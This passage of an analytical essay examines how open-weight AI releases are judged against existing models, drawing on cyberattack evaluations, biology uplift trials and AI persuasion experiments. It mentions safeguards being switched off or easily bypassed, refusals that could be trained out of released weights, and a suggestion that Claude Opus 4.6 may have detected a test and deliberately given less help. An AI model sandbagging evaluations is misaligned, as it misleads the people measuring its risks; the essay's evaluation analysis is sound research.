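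The software around the model also matters, as the dispute over AISLE's tests showed. Iozzo reports in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open-weight models were behind Opus at finding flaws in harder programs, but good software around them closed most of the gap. A fair test would give every model the software that suits it best, because improving it only for open-weight models would put the closed ones at a disadvantage.

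Safeguards also complicate the comparison, because evaluators usually switch them off for closed models. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the US models ran without the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers face. In the December test, Mythos 5 also ran without its safeguards, while AISI used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that it needed no jailbreak.

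Evaluators are right to switch safeguards off when measuring what a model can do, but the results are misleading about what the public can already get. According to The Decoder, the hacking abilities that these tests revealed in the US models are nearly impossible to reach through public interfaces. Mythos 5 was available mostly to vetted organisations. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore have given everyone else a new capability, even though a closed model had already had it for months. To learn what an open-weight release changes for ordinary attackers, evaluators should also test closed models with their safeguards on, and let the testers try to get round the safeguards.

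Refusals can hide the abilities of open-weight models too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals trained out, which anyone with the weights could make. A score that counts refusals as failures can therefore understate what a determined attacker could do with the model.

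Budgets can tilt a comparison even when they look equal. AISI allowed every model 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, but that many tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had a 2 percent chance of success each time, the chance that at least one run would succeed is

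1 − 0.98^71 ≈ 76 percent

The 2 percent figure is invented, and on a real network the first few failures might alert the defenders. But for attacks that someone can repeat cheaply, it is fairer to compare models on equal budgets in dollars than in tokens. AISI also checked whether a larger budget would change its results on the short tasks. With 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

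Finally, developers choose which tests they report and which models they compare theirs with. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's private software test the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai published no results for cyber benchmarks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 percent to 58.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. On Zero Energy, Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all 12 attempts, whereas GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A reader who saw only Moonshot's comparison could conclude that the open-weight model was ahead, even though the closed one is far better at attacking networks.

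A developer advertising a model wants it to look better than its rivals, but when arguing that a release is safe, the developer benefits if the rivals look at least as dangerous. It may therefore compare its model with the strongest rivals and put little effort into eliciting its own model's capabilities.

### Justifying a release by comparison

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss became an early template for justifying a release by comparison with existing models, because its design worked against the incentive to make a new model look no more dangerous than its rivals. The company gave extra training in biology and hacking only to its own model, so any error from the unequal treatment would overstate the risk that gpt-oss added. If OpenAI had trained only the rivals this way, the finding that gpt-oss added little risk would have meant almost nothing.

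The study also compared gpt-oss with o3, OpenAI's closed model, and with other open-weight models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its own "High" risk threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. Even the strengthened gpt-oss generally did worse than o3, so it was probably below that threshold too. This was evidence of how dangerous gpt-oss could be in total, but it did not show that publishing the weights would add little danger, because o3's users faced safeguards and monitoring. To show that, OpenAI needed the comparison with other open-weight models, whose users faced neither.

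Moonshot instead tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company explained how it had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced that ability before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data. Maier calls the company's account frank and unusual for a product launch, but points out that outsiders could not check its figures until the weights were public. By then, Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model if the figures were wrong.

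AISI's December results don't settle whether Moonshot's account is correct, though they may seem to contradict it. AISI did not test exploit development separately, and the designers of both Doing Life ranges had planted weaknesses in them. A model can be good at moving through a network by known methods and still be poor at turning a new flaw into an exploit. The results do show that a model with reduced exploit development skill could still move through small company networks well enough to complete attacks on them.

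It is also unclear how quickly a skilled attacker could undo the reduction. OpenAI improved gpt-oss's hacking ability with further training, and anyone with Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, suitable data and enough computing power could try the same. To measure how much protection Moonshot's change provides, an evaluator would have to retrain the model to write exploits, record the cost, and compare the result on ExploitBench with the released version and the best closed models.

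## Biology: public information and the ability to use it

In cybersecurity, anyone who doubts that a capability is already widely available can run a second model on the same code. In biology, nobody can run the equivalent test, which would mean asking people to make a weapon. People who claim a biological capability is already available therefore usually point out that the information is public, which is easier to check. They argue that a model adds no danger because it can tell an attacker only what is already on the internet.

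Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. The information an attacker needs is public.
2. He can find it and tell which parts are right.
3. He can turn it into a plan that suits his own materials and circumstances.
4. He can carry out the plan in a laboratory.
5. A model would not make any of this much easier.

People who make the argument usually defend only the first premise, which is largely true. The other four are about what people can do, and the best evidence on them comes from trials that compare participants who have a model with a control group that does not.

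### Whether novices can find the right answers

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. (An LLM is a large language model, and "in silico" means on a computer.) The problems came from eight tests, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. The control group could search the web but had to avoid language models, including the AI summaries in Google's results. The others could also use several leading models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3.

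Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with the models as without them (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with the models beat experts who had used the internet without AI.

Both groups could reach the same public facts, so if having the facts online were enough, the control group should have done about as well. The result is therefore strong evidence against the second and fifth premises, at least for novices. The study has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and a few found questions from two of the tests posted online in full. The models also often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices added little and sometimes made the answers worse.

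Safeguards did not seem to hinder them much. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models.

### Whether they can write a workable plan

Several trials have tested the third premise by asking people to plan an attack, or parts of one, on paper for experts to grade. The research institute RAND and OpenAI each published one in January 2024, and Anthropic reported another when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Amazon's came in July 2026, from Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

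| Trial | Participants | What the control group could use | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams of several types | The internet | No significant difference between plans |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | The internet | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, neither significant |
| Anthropic | Very few; trials of this kind had 8 to 10 people | Basic internet resources | People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high |
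| Amazon | 139 people with some college biology but no degree in it | An ordinary search engine | No "material" uplift |

RAND's result had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 64 percent of the time. But RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, which sometimes refused to help. OpenAI avoided refusals by giving its biologists a research version of GPT-4, but that model is now just as old.

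Anthropic's trial suggests the opposite, and it contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. But the trial had so few participants that one or two unusually good plans could have changed the average a lot. Anthropic also published little about how it graded the plans or why it chose its threshold for dangerous uplift.

Amazon's trial was much larger, and the graders did not know who had used the model, but its rule for declaring uplift was strict. Some participants wrote a plan with the model from the start, while others first wrote one without it and then used it to revise their work. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant in both comparisons, after a correction for making many comparisons, and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale. If each comparison independently had a 60 percent chance of detecting a real effect,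 both would detect it only 36 percent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks. Amazon's finding therefore does not show that the model did not help, though the same rule did detect uplift for radiological weapons.

Trained biologists may gain more from a model than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. When Anthropic tested experts on writing laboratory protocols, their scores were 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Both results were just short of the twofold increase that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic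 gave no confidence intervals, so these changes may be noise. Alternatively, Opus 4.6 may have detected the test and given less help than it could.

### Tacit skill

A good plan does not establish the fourth premise. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or teach because it comes from practice, such as how to tell when a cell culture looks unhealthy. If laboratory work depends on it, someone with perfect instructions could still fail.

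*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's study of past weapons programmes, makes the best-known historical case that written instructions were often not enough, even for states. When the Soviet Union moved production to a new plant, experienced staff had to go there and adapt the process, which took years. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with university-trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed.

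These cases are good evidence that money and published science do not guarantee success. They are weaker evidence for the importance of tacit skill, because the programmes also suffered from bad management and from secrecy that kept colleagues from talking. The cases are few, and they predate video tutorials and AI.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months by their estimate, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that the judgement needed for such diagnosis is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

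Jia and her co-authors, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences that American universities awarded in 2022 as evidence that those skills are common. The figure shows that many people have some training. It is weaker evidence about what someone could do alone, because students have teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask. The paper's claim about the simplest routes is also hard for outsiders to check, because it rightly leaves out the details.

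### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of the fourth premise, which the research organisation Active Site ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly divided 153 novices, mostly undergraduates with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, into two groups. Both groups worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled virus production.

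The control group could use search engines, online textbooks, YouTube and scientific databases. They could read discussion forums but not post questions, and the organisers blocked all language models. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

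The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people in the model group achieved (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the control group (6.6 percent). The models seemed more useful for parts of the work. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

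This is far below the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based problems with models of about the same age. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The model group also lost confidence in the models over the weeks, while the control group grew more convinced that models would have helped them.

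Even the few who completed the core tasks had not shown that they could carry out the whole process from start to finish. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. It did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

### Two readings of a null result

Active Site's trial had a null result, meaning it found no significant difference between its groups. One reading is that the models added nothing. Another is that they did help, but the trial was too small or too short to show it. It's also possible that the models of the time were too weak, and that newer ones would help.

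The trial was small, and so few participants succeeded that it could easily have missed even a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had also been too optimistic, expecting 12 and 27 percent. If the models had raised the number of people who completed the core tasks from about 5 to 9 or 10, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the increase.

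But a small trial can rule out a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest uplift that a safety study should be designed to catch. If the success rate with models had been five times the control group's, about 25 people using them would have completed the core tasks, but only four did. This is good evidence against a fivefold increase for these novices over eight weeks, but not against a twofold one. Forecasters surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold increase in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

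The trial was also short. A participant who attended every session spent 156 hours in the laboratory, about a month of full-time work, while a determined attacker could keep trying for a year. More time might help both groups equally or help the model group more, since its members tended to get further through each procedure.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) provides good evidence, from the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks, that weak models were part of the explanation. One core task began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many had requested several options, only some of them right, and 31 of the 60 ended up using a wrong combination or method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded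 at the hands-on part, and 12 of them (41 percent) did.

So the models had often given bad advice on the kind of problem where they should have been most useful. If the other 31 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 13 more would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

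Both readings concern what the models added. An availability claim also depends on how many people succeed without them.

| | Few succeed with the model | Many succeed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Few succeed without it | These people do not have the capability, and this model does not give it to them | The model supplies the capability |
| Many succeed without it | The model gets in the way | The capability is already available, and the model adds little |

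Showing that others can already do it requires the bottom right-hand result, and Active Site's main result is in the top left. In that study, 93 percent of the people who had only the internet failed, so it does not prove that a model only repeats what anyone can find online. The result supports the fifth premise for mid-2025 models and counts heavily against the fourth.

The cell-growing task comes much closer to showing availability. More than half of the control group learned to do it without a teacher or AI, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because it depends on tacit skill. A similar result in a trial of the whole process would prove the availability claim and be very bad news. Restricting models would then do little good, and governments would have to rely on other defences, such as controls on who can buy the materials.

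The control groups in all these trials had the internet but no AI, so the trials measure what a model adds to internet access alone. Measuring what a new release adds to the models people can already download would require a control group that uses one of those models.

### Tests written for experts

Human trials are slow and expensive, so developers rely much more on question-and-answer tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to create. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment went wrong. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025, o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties.

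Each question in the usual format lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. With four statements there are 15 possible selections, and with ten there are 1,023, so guessing rarely works. Experts can also understand a problem well and still get no credit because of one mistake. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues for help, which they would do in a real laboratory.

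Open-weight models now outscore experts on such tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared the company's new open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others. On the 107 virology questions that do not need images, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 percent, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 percent, and Kimi K3 50.5 percent. Experts scored 21.1 percent. On a related test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48 and 61 percent, where 31 percent is enough to beat the median expert. One of the 13 was GPT-OSS-120B, which is far smaller and cheaper to run than Kimi K3.

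Expert-level answers to difficult virology questions are therefore widely available, in a form that no developer can withdraw. Closed models may have little or no lead on these questions. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 52 percent on the virology test, though the two sets of results may not cover the same questions.

The tests leave out most of what made the laboratory trial hard. Someone who knows which details matter has already written each question in technical language, whereas a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. The virology test also excludes explicitly hazardous material, and Reflection AI left out the 172 questions with images, although judging what something looks like is a large part of laboratory work. A high score shows that good advice is available to someone who can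 ask for it properly.

Reflection AI used these results to make its own availability claim. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The test scores fit that claim. Beam came first on the pathogen test, but it led GLM-5.2 by only one correct answer in 300.

The company also ran a small trial with people that included the comparison the other trials lacked. Ten people worked with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, without any laboratory work. The median score was zero in both groups, which means at least half the people in each group got nothing right. A test that hard can hardly show whether one model helps more than the other, so the result is only weak evidence that Beam adds nothing. It doesn't support the idea that people with Kimi K3 could already do the task. An attacker could also train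 either model further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Evidence that is too dangerous to publish

A complete and correct set of instructions assembled from public sources would be the most direct proof that everything an attacker needs is on the internet, and an expert's list of what those sources omit or get wrong would be the most direct rebuttal. Publishing either would help an attacker, so public debate has to rely on weaker evidence.

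The debate favours whoever makes the looser claim, because someone can say the information is all public without showing any of it, while a biologist who knows which part is missing can't answer in detail. In the *Progressive* case, the magazine's defenders could point to reports on a library shelf, but a responsible biologist would not want to point to the equivalent.

Anterola and colleagues consider Anthropic's trials with experts the most relevant evidence on biological risk, but outsiders cannot repeat the trials. Readers have to trust the company's summary, whether the company concludes that a model is dangerous or safe.

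Secrecy does not explain every gap, though. A developer could publish the number of participants, their training, the tools the control group used and the confidence intervals without helping anyone make a weapon. Active Site published all of these for its trial, after a board that included biosecurity and national security experts had considered the risks. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no developer's model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

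Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep restricted archives for the hazardous parts. Researchers would register their methods there before a trial, and independent specialists would review them. The public still would not see the evidence, but people would no longer have to rely entirely on the word of a company that wants to release its model.

### Why there is no numerical threshold

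In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to set a threshold for biological risk that regulators could apply to every company. They started from the kind of calculation that Murray and colleagues used for cyberattacks, which multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They concluded that there was too little evidence to set a threshold.

In cybersecurity, researchers can estimate the number of attacks, how often they succeed, and the harm they cause from data such as breach reports and tests on simulated networks. In biology, the number of sophisticated attacks per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often one would succeed from start to finish, and any figure for the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these quantities, but there is no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

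As in a cyberattack, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 30 percent chance of producing a sound plan, a 2 percent chance of completing the laboratory work and a 5 percent chance of managing everything afterwards. His overall chance is 0.03 percent. A model that raises the first figure to 90 percent triples his overall chance to 0.09 percent, but even a perfect plan could not raise it above 0.1 percent. Any further increase would have to come from the physical stages, which most tests do not measure.

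The example may understate the risk, because an attacker can sometimes try more than one route through a stage. If two independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, an attacker who tries both has a 19 percent chance of passing that stage.

Anterola and colleagues looked for a test to base such estimates on, one that covered the whole process, left room for better models to score higher, and was accepted by more than one organisation. They found none. They suggest that a threshold could eventually apply when a model roughly doubles the chance of success, provided it helps at the stages that now hold attackers back. But nobody has yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates this would require.

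Those stages may also get easier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the equipment. The person making the request needs much less practical skill, although people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of its breakdowns. The published demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, and they do not show that a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work.

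## Persuasion: comparing models with people and with each other

No test is needed to show that persuasion is, in one sense, already widely available. People have always persuaded each other, and governments, advertisers and swindlers have long paid skilled people to do it. A model that changes minds therefore doesn't introduce a new ability, but it may change how much each attempt costs, how many people one actor can talk to at once, and how closely a message fits the person reading it.

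Persuasion is also a matter of degree. An exploit either takes over a machine or fails, but almost any message changes some people's views a little, so the useful measure is how much more a model changes them than an alternative would. Researchers can test this directly, which they cannot do with biological weapons, and have done so in conversations with tens of thousands of volunteers about subjects such as the minimum wage.

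### One result against several baselines

The simplest baseline is a control group that receives no persuasion and instead watches an unrelated video or chats about a neutral topic. Researchers can also compare a model with a written message, an ordinary person paid to persuade, a professional campaign or an earlier model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used several of these baselines at once. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or one of six leading closed models, and then rated their agreement again. The models moved people's ratings by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did.

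| What the models were compared with | Models' advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| A chat about a neutral topic | About 13 |
| Ordinary people paid by the hour | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |

The models' performance is the same in every row, but it looks more alarming in the first row than in the last, so people can cite whichever suits their argument.

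The advantage can disappear with a different baseline. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for helping illegal immigrants pay for college. It raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with an unrelated video. But a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case raised support by 0.35 points, so the model had no measurable advantage over that video.

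A written message and an earlier model are also demanding baselines for judging a model's persuasiveness. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), GPT-4.5 shifted people's views 3.6 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted views 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version.

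*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations. But the choice of model, the design of the conversation and the topic together explained about 82 percent of the variation between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how persuasive any particular model is.

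### From matching people to beating them

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid the human persuaders for success, because a weak human baseline makes a model look better than it is. In their first experiment, which had 1,242 participants, some people took a quiz while a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a human.

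Claude's effect is clearer in the results for wrong answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right. Accuracy was 62 percent when a human argued for wrong answers and 55 percent when Claude did, so Claude lowered accuracy about twice as much as the paid amateurs. But the amateurs wrote much less, averaging 14 words per question to Claude's 70.

Political campaigns are a harder baseline. In their second experiment, Chen, Kalla and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements on three issues, and the model did no better. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that newer models did better than advertisements, based on two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, four models raised the share of people who supported the immigration policy by an average of 20 percentage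 points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. The weakest model, Grok 4, raised it by 19 points.

On the minimum wage, the models' average effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's was 5.9. This comparison is weaker because the advertisement failed to display, so the researchers adapted a figure from their earlier study. Their second experiment tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without a human comparison.

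Better models may not be the whole reason for the reversal. The researchers had told the 2025 chatbots to build rapport and show compassion, as canvassers do. Those chatbots wrote about 280 words per conversation, while the later ones wrote more than 600. If some of the improvement came from the instructions, people could get that part of it from older models too.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do. But as Chen, Kalla and Le point out, the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments with different participants. The people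 who talked with the model also knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, set the hardest human baseline so far. Its 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others, whether debaters or ordinary participants, had an estimated effect above the models' average. Forty-three debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

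When the researchers made the models write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, the models no longer did better than the coached debaters. An unrestricted model replied within a second and wrote almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restricted models also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people changed their views, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

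The models therefore seem to outperform experts mostly because they produce more arguments in the same time. A propaganda office could get part of this advantage without AI by preparing answers in advance and pasting them in. The experiment prevented pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, which may have made the human baseline weaker than a well-organised team.

Claude Opus 4.6 also persuaded people to donate more than professional canvassers did. After talking with the model, people gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased donations by less than 7 pence. However, the canvassers had to work by text, and the result might be different face to face.

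### Whether an open-weight model would do

The two 2026 studies tested only closed models, so they show that several companies' products can outperform advertisements or experts, but not that anyone can download a model that does.

Liu and colleagues tested the open-weight model DeepSeek v3 in a follow-up experiment. Quiz takers followed its advice 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent for human persuaders, but the difference was not significant. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers. The human figures came from the first experiment, so the comparison was not randomised.

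The best evidence on open-weight models comes from the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. They first trained open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, which made no significant difference. They then added a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the first model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

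The judge's help raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger closed model. Its effect was also slightly larger than the 8.3 points that the elite debaters achieved in 2026, although the two studies used different issues and participants.

This does not quite prove that anyone with a laptop can persuade like GPT-4o, because the judge was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. Someone avoiding closed models would have to build a judge from an open-weight model, using thousands of conversations and a record of how far each person's opinion moved. Such data may be harder to get than the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 study, does not share most of the transcripts, partly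 because people could use them to train persuasive models.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested how well models could persuade another AI model, o4-mini, which played the role of a voter. The open-weight models QwQ-32b, Qwen3-32b and DeepSeek-V3 were among the best persuaders, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, persuading an AI model is weak evidence that they can change a person's mind.

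A direct test would put a current open-weight model into the same experiment as the closed models and the debaters. A large developer could afford to run it. The 2026 study used about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders, which was enough to measure the models' lead to within about 1.5 points.

### Outside a paid survey

Experiments so far give little support to the common worry that AI will tailor arguments to each person's weaknesses. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points to its persuasive effect on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An actor without personal data is therefore at little disadvantage in the conversation itself, although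 the data may still help in deciding whom to approach.

Getting people to talk to a chatbot is much harder. Participants in these experiments were paid, and conversations in the 2026 study of attitudes typically lasted 14 minutes. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement, but in only 73 of the resulting conversations did the user make at least two statements. They estimated that, at that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and change about 57,000 minds.

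The effects also fade. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they donated. Fading matters less to someone trying to influence a vote next week than to someone trying to change a country's politics.

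Repeating the conversation may help, but people can also learn to resist. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question. The decline came mainly from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, which suggests that people noticed it was unreliable. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that ChatGPT also persuaded people less after they had read a warning that it was biased against their party.

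None of these experiments measured what happens when one actor holds millions of conversations. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations could overestimate the total effect, because opponents can run their own models and the people who agree to talk may be the easiest to persuade. It could also underestimate the effect, because people who change their minds may persuade their friends, and the actor would collect the kind of data that made the small Llama model more persuasive.

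### What one changed mind costs

Cost is the clearest way to compare a model with what campaigns already do:

cost per changed mind = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those people whose view changes

Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated both quantities. An online video advertisement cost $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents per view. Finding someone through unpaid recruitment on Meta and holding a chatbot conversation with them cost $3.68. In the first experiment, the video and the chatbot had each raised support for the immigration policy by about 5 percentage points roughly a month later, so the researchers assumed that each changed 5 in 100 minds.

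To adjust the survey results for real life, the researchers then asked 12 experts how much of its effect an advertisement would keep, and used the lowest answer, 1 percent. They assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. Under these assumptions, the estimated cost per changed mind was $100 for an advertisement and $74 for a chatbot, or as little as $48 with other ways of recruiting people.

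The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on treating the two differently, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated its effect. The result changes completely if both keep the same share:

| Share of the survey effect that remains | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14 percent (the experts' median for advertisements) | $7 | $526 |
| 100 percent | $1 | $74 |

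A conversation's effect probably lasts better than an advertisement's, because the person has chosen to take part. But even if a chatbot kept all of its effect and advertisements kept 14 percent of theirs, advertisements would still be cheaper, at $7 compared with $74. Newer models narrow this gap but don't close it. If a model is 2.3 times as persuasive as an advertisement, as in the 2026 result on the minimum wage, the chatbot's cost falls from $74 to about $32.

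Nearly all of the chatbot's cost comes from finding people to talk to it. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, the same as one view of the advertisement. An actor who already has an audience, such as the owner of a popular chatbot, would pay about $1 per changed mind if the whole effect lasted, or $7 if 14 percent of it did. A person paid £12 an hour would cost £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. AI conversations are therefore much cheaper than human ones, but most propagandists would still have to pay to reach an audience.

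These rough figures date from early 2025, and newer models write longer replies, which cost more to produce. A "changed mind" here means one more person who supports a policy a month later, not one more vote.

### How companies treat persuasion

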